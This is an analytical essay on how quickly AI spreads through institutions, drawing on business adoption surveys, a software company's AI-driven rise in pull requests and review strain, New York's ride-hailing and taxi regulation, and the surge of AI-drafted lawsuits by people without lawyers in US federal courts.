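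In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, partly to correct the many readers who had turned to their earlier essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. They wrote that anyone persuaded by one disappointing release had possibly misunderstood the thesis, which does not depend on progress in models slowing down. They also conceded that their worldview can seem almost tautological, and said they state it because others believe in superintelligence. A worldview like that is hard to test, but their forecast of decades rather than years is easier to test because we can compare it with what companies do.

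### Two replies

Companies might be able to adopt agents without the rebuilding that delayed the electric motor. A factory owner who wanted unit drive had to buy new machines, put up a new building and wait for a power line. A company that wants an agent already has computers and an internet connection, and the agent can use the same browser, email and databases as its employees. Where two systems don't connect, the agent can often write software to connect them. Rinehart leaves open whether companies can add AI to their existing processes or must redesign them, as they had to for electricity. If adding it is enough, adaptation, the slowest of Narayanan and Kapoor's stages, will be much shorter than it was for electricity.

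The argument is persuasive about installation, but it covers little else that adaptation requires. Software cannot decide who is responsible for a mistake, how many people should check the work or which department should shrink. The tax inspectors described earlier had an accurate model but lost the benefit because nobody had decided how to act on its warnings.

Another reply comes from oliviahelens, who accepts in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 newsletter essay, that change may be slow but argues that a slow change can still be unlike any before it. On this view, earlier technologies gave people better tools for acting on the world with their minds, whereas AI can take over the thinking. The electric motor is therefore the wrong precedent, even if it predicts the pace of adoption well. oliviahelens also disputes the evidence on pace, arguing that Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with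 the personal computer, which was expensive, when social media, search and the smartphone are closer comparisons and spread in years rather than decades. A further objection is that a survey of adults leaves out the AI that companies run inside their own software.

These objections matter a great deal to predictions of what AI will eventually do, but less to Hammond's argument, which depends on how fast agents spread. oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be entirely right about diffusion, and that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. A very large change spread over several decades would give courts and agencies time to reform. It might still overwhelm them, as factory spinning overwhelmed British parishes over about sixty years, but Hammond would then need a different explanation.

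### How many companies use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys about 1.2 million businesses in rotation on whether they use AI. According to Rinehart, 3.7% used it to produce goods or services in September 2023 and 9.9% did in September 2025. The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, such as drafting letters or sorting invoices. The share on the new question was about 18%, but most of the apparent jump came from the change in wording. The share then rose to 22% over eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026.

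Adoption grew by about 3 percentage points a year on the old question and by about 6 on the new one. At 6 points a year, half of American businesses would be using AI early in 2031. Motors took ten years, from 1909 to 1919, to go from 25% to 53% of factory power, so AI would make a similar gain in about half the time. But this comparison makes AI's spread look faster than it is, because the figures for motors measure how much of the work they did, while a business counts as an AI user even if only one employee uses a chatbot. The rotating sample also consists mostly of small firms, because most firms are small.

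Large companies are further along. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. McKinsey advises companies on AI and has little reason to understate its benefits, so the flat figure is stronger evidence than the rising one. It could hide larger gains within the 37%, because it counts small and large effects alike. But if agents had begun to pay off for many new users, we would expect the share to have risen.

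People also misjudge how AI affects their own work. Rinehart describes a trial in which 16 experienced software developers carried out 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had added 19%. The tools dated from early 2025 and agents have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is out of date. The gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to prefer records of work to surveys of managers. Rinehart also reports one of the best early measurements, from a company that gave 5,179 customer support staff an AI assistant in stages. They resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled workers improved by about 34%, while the most experienced hardly changed.

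### Twice as much code

Software companies are the best place to look for fast adoption. Their work is already digital, their staff understand the tools, and agents are better at programming than at most other office work. Developers also leave detailed records. They submit finished work as "pull requests", batches of changes that a colleague normally reviews before they join the main program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that developers should double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. The company paid for AI tools without limits on use. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with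 the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

The company had nearly doubled its output per developer by April 2026, ten months after the announcement. The announcement itself changed little. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising, but it doubled only after roughly nine months of use. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The added pull requests were also larger, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

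These results give some support to both sides of the argument. The immediate 12% gain suggests that a developer can benefit from AI without any reorganisation, and ten months is very short compared with the electric motor's forty years. But most of the gain came with practice, and it was concentrated in newer parts of the company's software and barely present in the old ones, much as steam-era buildings held factories back. He and colleagues regard this company as an upper bound rather than a typical case. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

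A pull request is only a step towards something a customer can use. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Such a large loss between the first step and the last is what one would expect when AI speeds up only part of a process. If writing code takes a share *s* of the total work and AI makes that part *g* times as fast, then

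overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / g)

An increase of 180% means that *g* is 2.8, and a 30% increase in releases means an overall speed-up of 1.3. These figures are consistent if writing code was about 36% of the work. Then even instantaneous coding would raise releases by only 56%, unless the company also sped up design, review and testing. This calculation is an illustration, since 180% is the top of a range and more activity is not quite the same as more speed. But it shows why better agents alone might do little to increase final output.

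### Review as the bottleneck

In the company that He and colleagues studied, the strain appeared in code review, where the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company did not have to undo or fix changes more often than before, so the reduced scrutiny had done no visible harm by April 2026. This is reassuring, but some software faults take years to appear, and the study could not have detected those.

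Other companies have the same difficulty. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Reviewers complained that pull requests had become larger and more numerous, and that authors took too little responsibility for code AI had written for them. AI can catch many small errors, but somebody still has to understand the program's purpose. Of those who answered the question, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards larger matters such as design and intent, and 56% spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem.

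Developers who used AI to review code did not report less difficulty keeping up. This counts against the hope that a company can remove the bottleneck just by adding agents to review code. AI review may still be useful, because the developers with the longest queues may have been the first to try it. The developers rated other remedies higher: more time and resources from the company for review, and more checking by authors before they submit code. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors put their code through a round of AI review first.

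Organisations disagree about how far companies should go. In the instructions it gives its agents, StrongDM, a software company, forbids human code review. Debian, which produces a free operating system, and OWASP, a software security organisation, require a person to review every change. Human code review is a small institution that exists to keep faults out of programs. At StrongDM something else has taken over that function, and at the company with the doubled output this had partly happened in less than a year. So agents can very quickly displace an institution, rather than just strain it, when its owner wants them to and no law prevents it.

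The difference between submitting work and judging it also affects the speed premise. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an organisation needs time to reorganise, but people can send it more work before it has done so. One developer with an agent could submit more code on the first day, while reviewers and managers spent months working out how to deal with it. Slow diffusion inside organisations therefore doesn't protect them from overload, and may prolong it if outsiders adopt agents first. A company has an advantage over a public office because it employs both the people who submit work and the people who review it, so it can tell the submitters to check their work or send less.

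### Young workers

So far, the signs of disruption in employment are limited to young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. Rinehart, describing the evidence available in November 2025, noted that older workers in exposed occupations had kept their jobs.

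One plausible explanation is that AI now does the simpler tasks that companies used to give to beginners. Rinehart suggests another, that AI has made hiring harder. Applicants can now produce polished applications with little effort, so employers learn less from reading them. This hurts beginners more than experienced workers, who can still point to their record. If Rinehart is right, young people's employment could recover once employers find a better way to assess them. Both explanations may be true, and we can't tell from the employment gap alone how much each contributes. Companies might also have cut junior hiring in exposed occupations for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher interest rates or too much recruitment during the pandemic.

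In productivity experiments, AI helped the least experienced support workers most. That should make beginners more attractive to employers, which makes the pattern more puzzling. But if each beginner gets more done, a company can hire fewer of them, especially if the amount of beginners' work is fixed. In software, the scarce skill is now judging other people's code, which developers have traditionally learned by writing code and having seniors criticise it. Half of the developers who answered Newman and colleagues' question said that review had become less valuable for learning new approaches, while 28% disagreed. Companies that hire fewer beginners and teach them less may find it harder in a few years to recruit the experienced reviewers they already lack.

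## Ride-hailing and the city taxi commissions

Ride-hailing, Hammond's small-scale precedent for AI, spread through newcomers, who had nothing to rebuild, unlike the owners of steam-era factories. In the third part of the Foundation for American Innovation series *AI and Leviathan*, he argues that apps such as Uber and Lyft forced a "microcosmic regime change" on cities worldwide. He writes that taxis in New York went from about 90% of trips to about 10% in five years, and that control of the market passed from a public commission to competing private platforms. The change was fast, but the city's trip records don't support those percentages, and the commission now regulates about twice as many vehicles as it did in 2014.

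### What a taxi licence did

Someone who hails a cab on the street rides with a stranger they will probably never meet again, so a dishonest driver loses little by overcharging. Cities dealt with this problem by licensing taxis. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *2014 Taxicab Fact Book* explains that every yellow taxi needed one of 13,437 medallions, licences that owners could sell or lease. The commission set the fare, inspected each car three times a year and licensed the drivers. The limit on medallions restrained traffic and kept taxis busy, but it also protected medallion owners from competition.

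Yellow taxis picked up 94% of their passengers in Manhattan or at the airports. In the rest of the city, people usually phoned a livery, a car from a neighbourhood company. Liveries and "black cars", which mostly served corporate clients, could take only advance bookings. In return, the city let the companies set their own fares and did not limit the number of cars.

### How the apps got round it

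The apps dealt with the passenger's problem differently. They showed a price or an estimate before the ride and recorded the route. Ratings gave drivers a reputation to protect, even with passengers they would never see again. When cars were scarce, the fare went up, which brought out more drivers and put off some passengers. These features lowered the transaction costs of hiring a car from a stranger. They did nothing about congestion, because the people delayed in traffic are not parties to the ride.

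Uber started in New York in 2011, using cars and drivers that already had for-hire licences. The ban on street pickups had kept black cars out of the taxi market because booking one took time. Once a phone could bring a black car in a few minutes, passengers had little reason to care whether they rode in one or in a taxi. In San Francisco, Lyft and others went further in 2012 and began sending out ordinary drivers in their own cars. California did not create a legal category for these services until September 2013.

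By the time officials acted, the companies had customers who would object to losing the service. New York's leaders first proposed a cap on the apps' growth around June 2015, when the apps provided about 100,000 trips a day, according to Parrott (2022). Uber campaigned against the cap among its riders, and the city dropped the plan within weeks. App trips then rose by 122% in 2016, 72% in 2017 and 47% in 2018, which made them more than five times as numerous in 2018 as in 2015.

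This growth did not depend on taxi owners changing anything. Drivers supplied the cars, passengers already had phones, and investors covered the losses on cheap fares. But it is hard to tell how much of the growth was due to the technology and how much to the extra cars. The Slow Boring newsletter post *Ride-sharing apps are good, actually* describes the real gain in dense cities as an "end-around" of the limits on taxi supply. New York's taxi apps offer some support for this view. Passengers could summon a yellow or green taxi through an app, yet the commission's *2018 TLC Factbook* reports that even the busiest neighbourhood averaged only 73 such requests a day. Over roughly the same period, the number of active for-hire vehicles outside the taxi fleet rose from 19,000 to more than 90,000. Hailing by app therefore made much less difference where the number of cars and the fare stayed fixed,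 though the taxi apps may also have been worse products.

### What the trip records show

The table gives average trips per day. "Taxis" covers yellow taxis and the green taxis that the city introduced in 2013 to serve areas outside central Manhattan. "Apps" covers companies that dispatch more than 10,000 trips a day, such as Uber and Lyft. "Other" covers the remaining liveries, black cars and limousines.

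| Year | Taxis | Apps | Other | Taxis' share of all trips | Taxis' share of taxi and app trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 404,000 | 254,000 | 108,000 | 53% | 61% |
| 2017 | 343,000 | 435,000 | 91,000 | 39% | 44% |
| 2018 (to June) | 322,000 | 601,000 | 80,000 | 32% | 35% |
| 2019 | about 250,000 | 701,000 | about 60,000 | 25% | 27% |
| 2024 | about 110,000 | 653,000 | 54,000 | 14% | 15% |

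The first three rows come from the 2018 Factbook. The 2019 row combines the apps' daily trips with the market shares in the commission's *2020 TLC Factbook* (2020). The last row uses annual totals from the commissioner's testimony in citymeetings.nyc's *TLC industry overview and trip statistics* (2025). It counts trips outside the other two groups as taxi trips.

Hammond's starting figure of 90% holds only if one leaves out liveries. In its 2014 book, the commission estimated that yellow taxis carried 600,000 passengers a day and liveries about 500,000, which gives taxis 55% of the combined total. The livery figure may be too high, because livery companies began filing electronic trip records only in April 2015, and those records show far fewer trips. But even in 2016, when the ride-hailing apps were already large, "other" cars made one trip in seven.

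Taxis had every trip before Uber arrived, so their share of taxi and app trips must have been about 90% at some point. A rough estimate for mid-2015 is 82%, based on Parrott's figure for the apps, the green taxis' peak of 57,637 trips a day (Staten Islander, 2026) and about 407,000 yellow taxi trips a day. The yellow taxi figure is based on *New York Taxis Are Still Dominating Uber* (Farber, 2016), which reported 11.1 million taxi trips for April 2016, 9% fewer than a year earlier. The taxis' share probably fell below 90% a year or so before mid-2015. By 2019 it was 27%. It may have come close to 10% in the worst months of the pandemic, but the apps did not cause all of that decline.

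The apps grew at first mostly by taking passengers from taxis, and later mostly by adding trips to the market. Todd Schneider (2016) reports in *Taxi, Uber, and Lyft Usage in New York City* that yellow taxis lost 60,000 trips a day between January 2015 and January 2016, while Uber gained 70,000. From 2016 to 2019 the apps gained about 447,000 trips a day, while taxis lost about 150,000 and the other cars nearly 50,000, so more than half of the apps' growth was additional trips. Schaller Consulting, a transport consultancy, describes the same sequence.

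After 2019, taxi trips fell by more than half, while trips on the apps fell by about 7%. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission reports that taxi trips in 2021 were 64% below their 2019 level. The pandemic emptied the Manhattan offices and hotels that taxis depended on, which explains the later decline better than new competition does, although the apps probably made it harder for taxis to recover.

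Liveries lost business faster than yellow taxis did. Livery trips fell 54%, from 3.1 million in May 2016 to 1.4 million in May 2019, according to monthly counts in the commission's *State of Industry in July 2023* (2023). Yellow taxis lost about 35% between 2016 and 2019. Liveries offered much the same service as Uber, a car that came when called. Yellow taxi licences still carried the sole right to pick people up on the street in central Manhattan, which gave their holders some protection even after the apps had found a way around the licence.

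### The medallion owners

A medallion cost about $200,000 in 2002 and more than $1 million in 2014, but by 2018 some sold for less than $200,000. The number of trips fell much less. In the first half of 2018, yellow taxis made 61% as many trips a day as they had between 2009 and 2013.

The difference arises because a medallion's price depends on the profits that buyers expect from a limited supply of taxis. Suppose a medallion brings in $50,000 a year beyond what the driver could earn elsewhere. If buyers want a 5% return and expect that profit to last forever, they will pay $1 million. If they come to expect only $10,000 a year, they will pay $200,000. A moderate loss of passengers can reduce profits this much because the costs of the car and driver hardly change.

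The apps were only part of the cause. A New York Times investigation in 2019 found that lenders had driven up medallion prices with loans that many buyers could never repay. The city had also auctioned medallions and advertised them as an investment. Many owners were immigrant drivers who had borrowed against the inflated price, and hundreds went bankrupt. Several drivers killed themselves in 2018. Goldstein writes in the trade magazine column *Black Car Report* that these deaths prompted calls for the city to act on drivers' incomes.

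Debt relief for small medallion owners came years later. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission reports that its programme has secured more than $472 million in debt forgiveness since March 2021. The programme had approved 2,046 owners by mid-2025, an average of roughly $230,000 each. *NYC TLC Market Update* (AutoMarketplace, 2025) counted 3,196 unused medallions in storage and about 10,390 active yellow taxis in August 2025.

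### Was the regulator replaced?

The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission at first lacked both information and legal power. "It used to be the apps had all the information, and we didn't," its acting head, Bill Heinzen, said in FOX 5 NY's *A look at the impact ride-sharing has had on NYC's taxis*. The commission gained that information from trip records, which companies began filing in 2015. In August 2018 the mayor signed Local Law 147, which froze new for-hire vehicle licences for a year. The commission testified in 2019 that the law let it limit the number of these vehicles for the first time.

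The limit was still in force in 2026, with new licences available only for wheelchair-accessible cars. The commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026) counted 103,618 licensed for-hire vehicles in the city, down from 120,126 in August 2019. Passengers have hardly suffered. Average waits have stayed between 4.5 and 6.6 minutes since 2018, though the smaller market after the pandemic made it easier to keep them short.

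From 2019 the city also required the app companies to pay drivers a minimum for each trip. The formula was meant to leave a full-time driver with at least $15 an hour after expenses. It raised the minimum when drivers spent less of their time carrying passengers, so idle drivers made trips more expensive for the companies. Uber and Lyft responded by locking drivers out of their apps at quiet times, and some drivers reported losing nearly half their income. The commission tightened the rules in 2025.

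Some interventions failed. After a study for the city found that app cars typically cruised empty 41% of the time, the commission ordered the companies to reduce this in Manhattan. A judge struck the order down in December 2019. The city's green taxis did worse, making 1,304 trips a day in February 2026, almost 98% below their peak.

Public vetting of drivers continued throughout. According to the commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), anyone who wants to drive for Uber in New York must still pass a drug test, give fingerprints and take a 24-hour course. Private platforms have replaced the commission in setting fares for most trips, and their ratings provide some of the day-to-day discipline of drivers. But the commission kept its function and gained new powers, so the overall outcome in New York is a reform. Competition with taxis has also eased, and in one recent month Uber passed more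 than 800,000 ride requests in Manhattan to taxis.

Hammond could have found a better example in Texas, where a local regulator did lose its function, although through an act of the state legislature. Austin required fingerprint checks for app drivers, and its voters upheld the rule in May 2016. Uber and Lyft left the city. A year later the legislature took away cities' power to regulate the companies and accepted background checks that the companies arranged themselves.

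Several European governments stopped the services or forced them to change. In 2014 and 2015, courts in Spain and Germany banned UberPop, which used drivers without professional licences. Uber left Hungary in 2016 and Denmark in 2017 after new laws made its model unworkable, and later returned to both by working with licensed taxi companies. In December 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that Uber was a transport service, which confirmed that member states could regulate it as one. London twice refused to renew Uber's licence, but the company kept operating during its appeals and won a new licence each time.

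The phones and software were much the same in all these places, so the law explains much of the difference in outcome. In New York the apps overtook taxis in February 2017, about six years after Uber arrived, whereas electric motors took about 35 years to supply half of American factory power. Passengers could switch one ride at a time without waiting for taxi owners to reorganise, and the city took more than three years to pass a cap after first proposing one. Newcomers can grow faster than a regulator can respond where customers are free to go elsewhere and the law leaves a gap or goes unenforced, but people who need a federal court's judgment or an agency's records usually have no alternative.

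## US federal courts and lawsuits written with AI

Federal courts have unusually little control over their workload. The magazine Clarkesworld could stop taking stories when AI-written ones flooded in, but a court cannot stop taking lawsuits or hire more judges. Only Congress can create judgeships, and it has added few since 1990 (Shah and Levy, 2026, *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*). Americans have had the right to sue in federal court without a lawyer, known as filing *pro se*, since 1789. The effort of drafting kept most of them from doing so, because a plaintiff must show that the case belongs in federal court and plead enough facts to survive an early request to dismiss it. Chatbots now do much of this drafting for almost nothing. If institutions become overloaded when using them takes less effort, the federal courts should be among the first affected.

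### The rise in plaintiffs without lawyers

Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from fiscal 2005 to fiscal 2026 (the federal fiscal year ends on 30 September). They left out prisoners' cases and mass litigation, such as suits over product recalls.

| Fiscal year | Cases without a lawyer | Share of civil cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (average) | 23,210 | about 11% |
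| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

Cases in which at least one party had no lawyer account for 59% of the growth in civil filings over the average before ChatGPT. The number of cases with lawyers did not fall, which suggests that many of the additional people suing without lawyers would otherwise not have sued. Nearly all the growth in cases without lawyers came from plaintiffs. About 19,700 cases a year had a plaintiff without a lawyer in the years before ChatGPT, and 39,167 did in fiscal 2025. Cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer became slightly rarer.

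The growth was also confined to certain kinds of case. Shah and Levy divided 86 legal categories into two groups by how often people went without a lawyer before AI. The share of people without a lawyer rose steeply in the "simple" group, which includes civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, and barely changed in the "complex" group, which includes patents and insurance. The courts publish standard complaint forms for categories that make up 63% of the simple cases and none of the complex ones, so the simple group does contain more formulaic work.

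A small model explains the pattern. Suppose people hire a lawyer when the lawyer is worth at least the price *p* to them, and let *F(p)* be the share for whom the lawyer is worth less. If AI reduces what a lawyer is worth by an amount *a*, the share who go without rises by

F(p + a) − F(p) ≈ a × f(p)

where *f(p)* measures how many people were close to indifferent. Many were in civil rights cases and few in patent cases. But the formula gives the same result if lawyers raise their fees by *a*, so the concentration in simple cases cannot by itself show that AI was the cause. Higher fees should also have reduced the number of cases with lawyers, however, and that did not happen.

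A second study, Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se*, found a change of similar size in about 2.8 million filings. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 16.94% afterwards. The share's growth rose from less than 0.1 percentage points a year to 3 points a year. There was no clear jump at the release itself, which is consistent with people gradually learning what chatbots could do. By the last quarter of fiscal 2025, the share had reached 22.3%.

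### Immigration petitions in Vermont

The most extreme local increase was in Vermont, where cases filed by people without lawyers rose from about 45 a year to 307 in fiscal 2023 and 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the new cases asked for a writ of mandamus, a court order that makes an official perform a duty. US Citizenship and Immigration Services was taking two years or more to decide some routine applications, and applicants wanted a judge to order a decision. Shah and Levy describe online groups that had been sharing instructions since 2023 for drafting the petition with AI and filing it in Vermont's federal court, which is small and works quickly.

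A widely read Reddit guide recommended drafting the petition with Microsoft's free Copilot and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to review it. The guide appeared in December 2024, after the fiscal year in which filings peaked, so it illustrates the practice but could not have started it. Each petitioner had a real application and a real delay, which fits Hammond's description of appropriate use on an unprecedented scale. The petitions shifted some of an overloaded institution's burden to the federal courts.

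The Vermont petitions also show a weakness in dividing cases into simple and complex. They count as complex because lawyers used to file most cases in their category, but people with no legal training could follow the steps once somebody had written them out. Other kinds of case that now look too difficult for chatbots could change in the same way. Vermont is too small to explain the national rise, though. Without it, the share for fiscal 2024 in Shah and Levy's case-level database would have been 16.6% instead of 17.1%. That database gives higher figures than the official counts in the table.

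### How much of the rise is due to AI

Shah and Levy call their study descriptive. Everyone gained access to each chatbot at once, so the courts can be compared only with their own past, not with courts without AI. To look for AI more directly, they ran Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on 1,600 randomly chosen complaints, 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the last figure could plausibly be anything from 13% to 24%.

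The sample includes complaints by lawyers. It under-represents people without lawyers, because lawyers, journalists and researchers upload most of the documents in the archive it comes from. The detector's results therefore show that AI-written text has reached the federal courts, but not how many of the 41,490 cases AI helped to produce.

Cohen-Sasson examined 12,842 complaints written by people without lawyers, all from the two categories where filings had grown most. He scored each for even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that AI systems overuse. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly, so he counted only the increase in the share of high-scoring complaints, which was 13.9 percentage points for freely written complaints and 4.3 points for those on court forms. Quarterly filings without a lawyer had meanwhile risen by 55%, so about 35% of the later filings were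 above the earlier level. Even if every visibly AI-written complaint was filed only because of AI, these complaints would explain only about two-fifths of the increase in filings. The rest must come from help that leaves no trace in the text, such as advice on whether to sue, or from causes other than AI.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues for other causes. It wrongly says that all 1,600 complaints came from people without lawyers, and it treats those complaints as the centre of the study. The rise from 11% to 16.8% comes from the full record of filings and would hold even if the detector did not work. But the critique also raises more serious objections.

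It dates the rise to 2021, before ChatGPT. In the case-level database, the share without a lawyer fell from 14.1% in fiscal 2019 to 12.5% in 2021 and returned to 14.1% in 2022. It then rose to 14.9% in 2023, 17.1% in 2024 and 19.9% in 2025. The share did rise after 2021, but until late 2022 the increase only made up for the fall during the pandemic.

Georgetown Law also points to household debt, since people who fall behind get sued and cannot afford lawyers. Those people would be defendants, however, and the number of cases with only an unrepresented defendant fell. Hardship might still lead people to sue, for instance to fight a foreclosure. Fee waivers offer a rough test, because a plaintiff who cannot afford the $405 filing fee can ask the court to waive it. According to Cohen-Sasson, the share of unrepresented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Together with his counts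 of filings, this implies that cases with waivers grew by about 31% and those without by about 72%. Poverty may have contributed, but most of the growth came from people who did not get a waiver.

The critique is right about the Great Recession. Shah and Levy say that the recession did not disturb a previously stable rate, citing Gough and Taylor Poppe's *(Un)Changing Rates of Pro Se Litigation in Federal Court*. That paper reports an average of 11.7% between 1999 and 2018, but the rate ranged from 9.9% in 2006 to 13.8% in 2012. Gough and Taylor Poppe found no significant trend over the whole period, which is compatible with a rise that later reversed. A bad economy may therefore be able to move the rate by several points. However, the earlier rise added 3.9 points over six years, while the recent one added 5.4 points between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025.

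Weaker federal enforcement plausibly caused part of the increase in 2025. Georgetown Law reports that by October of that year the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions and the Justice Department's civil rights division had lost 70% of its lawyers. People whom the government no longer protects may sue for themselves. Weaker enforcement cannot explain fiscal 2024, when the share had already risen by 3 points, because that year ended before the administration took office. The count grew most in fiscal 2025, when AI and weaker enforcement were both factors, and nobody has separated their effects.

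Georgetown Law objects that nobody had validated the detector, Pangram, on legal text. The 800 complaints from before 2023 are in effect such a test, and Pangram wrongly flagged at most one of them. This answers the concern about false positives for complaints like those in the sample. It is less reassuring for people who write English as a second language, whom detectors have tended to flag wrongly, because the archive contains too few complaints by people without lawyers. Georgetown Law also warns that detectors miss AI text that someone has reworded, but that would make the true share of AI-written complaints higher than the measured one.

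AI probably caused a substantial part of the rise. The timing fits, and nearly every state passed its previous record, which rules out most local explanations. But debt and federal policy could also explain a national rise, and no one has a good estimate of AI's share. The study had also not been peer reviewed as of May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2026).

### More work, but no visible delay

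To measure how much work the new cases created for the courts, Shah and Levy matched the cases to 46 million docket entries. A docket is the court's record of everything that happens in a case, such as motions, responses, orders and hearings. The matched data come from 54 of the 94 federal districts. From late 2022 to mid-2025, the number of entries per court in the first 180 days of cases without a lawyer was 64% above its earlier average. By the second quarter of 2025, it was 158% above that average.

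Most of this growth came from an increase in the number of cases, but entries per case also rose, from 16.9 to 23.3 (38%). In cases where both sides had lawyers, they rose from 18.2 to 22.5, so lawyers may be using AI to write more as well. Entries are only a rough measure of work, since a one-line notice counts as much as a motion that takes a judge a day to read.

Measuring delay is harder because many recent cases are still open. Suppose that half of all cases take 6 months and the other half 18. A year after a group of cases arrives, only the short ones have closed, so the average closed case seems to have taken 6 months, when the true average is a year. Recent cases will always look faster than old ones if one counts only those that have ended. Shah and Levy avoid this by fixing a period, usually 180 days, and keeping only cases that began at least that long before their data end on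 31 December 2025. For each month's filings they then calculate

share closed within 180 days = cases closed within 180 days / all cases observed for at least 180 days

The share stayed within its pre-pandemic range, and 90-day and 365-day periods gave similar results. Cases with lawyers did not slow either. However, the 180-day measure excludes cases filed after early July 2025, and Cohen-Sasson's highest share comes from July to September of that year. The 365-day measure excludes all of 2025. The finding therefore covers only the start of the surge, and a backlog among slower cases could have formed later.

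By mid-2025, courts were closing more than 4,000 self-represented cases a quarter within 180 days of filing, up from about 2,000, without a matching increase in judges. All civil filings had risen about 14% above their long-run average, which would have caused long delays in a queue close to capacity, like the one described earlier. Cases took no longer, so the courts either had spare capacity or spent less time on each case. If they spent less time, the filings may have been better drafted or the courts may have read them less carefully, and the closure figures don't show which. Reviewers at the software company whose output doubled also kept up, partly by approving more changes without comment.

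These cases were also a fairly small part of judges' work to begin with. Gough and Taylor Poppe estimated that all cases without a lawyer, including those of prisoners, made up 28% of filings but about 23% of the judicial workload. They used the average time for each type of case and did not allow for the extra help judges give people without lawyers, so the workload figure may be too low.

Georgetown Law objects to calling these filings a "burden", since nobody has shown that AI made the claims weaker. But good cases take up judges' time too, so the filings could be a burden even if the claims are no weaker. Weak claims would matter a great deal for the remedy, since a court can dismiss them quickly. Shah and Levy found little change in the results of cases that ended within 180 days. Judges dismissed 63% of them, compared with 60% before. Settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and outright losses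 fell from 19% to 13%. Plaintiffs or defendants without lawyers won less than 1% of the time in both periods.

Cohen-Sasson's results look worse for AI. Complaints with signs of AI drafting contained more legal citations than others, but judges dismissed 61.1% of these complaints, compared with 53.6% of the rest. He suggests that chatbots may add citations without strengthening the facts behind a claim, or encourage people to file weak claims. But he compared only cases that had ended. AI drafting became more common over time, so the flagged cases are probably more recent on average, and recent cases that have already ended are disproportionately quick dismissals. This problem, which Shah and Levy corrected for, could explain some of the gap. Some people who use AI do win. Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) describes a father in a cross-border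 custody dispute who wrote his filings with ChatGPT's help and won an order from Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor.

### How judges have responded

Some judges welcome the change. In *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits*, Kim (2026) interviewed Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, who gets through AI-drafted motions faster than those people write themselves. Judges must read such filings charitably, and some used to be handwritten and nearly illegible. Braswell also uses AI to vet documents, but must check for invented cases and quotations. Other judges see new kinds of work. Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in California, had to explain to a plaintiff who had slipped in a shop why the case was not worth the $700,000 the plaintiff sought, apparently on ChatGPT's advice.

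Courts punish invented citations, but usually lightly when the offender has no lawyer. They fined at least 24 such people between mid-2023 and March 2026, more than half of them from December 2025 onward, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. The largest award was more than $66,000. In a more typical case, a school district in Oklahoma asked for $7,000 after an employee cited fictitious cases, and the judge fined him $500, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026). Two dozen fines in almost three years will deter few people when courts receive more than 40,000 cases in a single year. Heavier fines would deter more people, including people with good claims who trusted a bad citation.

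Courts can also limit how people file. Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire* reports that some courts have banned the use of AI altogether, which is hard to enforce when a judge cannot be sure who wrote a document. An older federal rule of procedure may do more, because it lets people without lawyers file electronically only if a court order or local rule allows it. The Federal Circuit (2026) relied on that rule in February when it turned down a litigant who claimed a right to file electronically. Where a court requires paper, someone still has to print and deliver a complaint that an agent drafted in minutes. The rule therefore preserves some of the effort of filing a lawsuit, for strong claims as well as weak ones.

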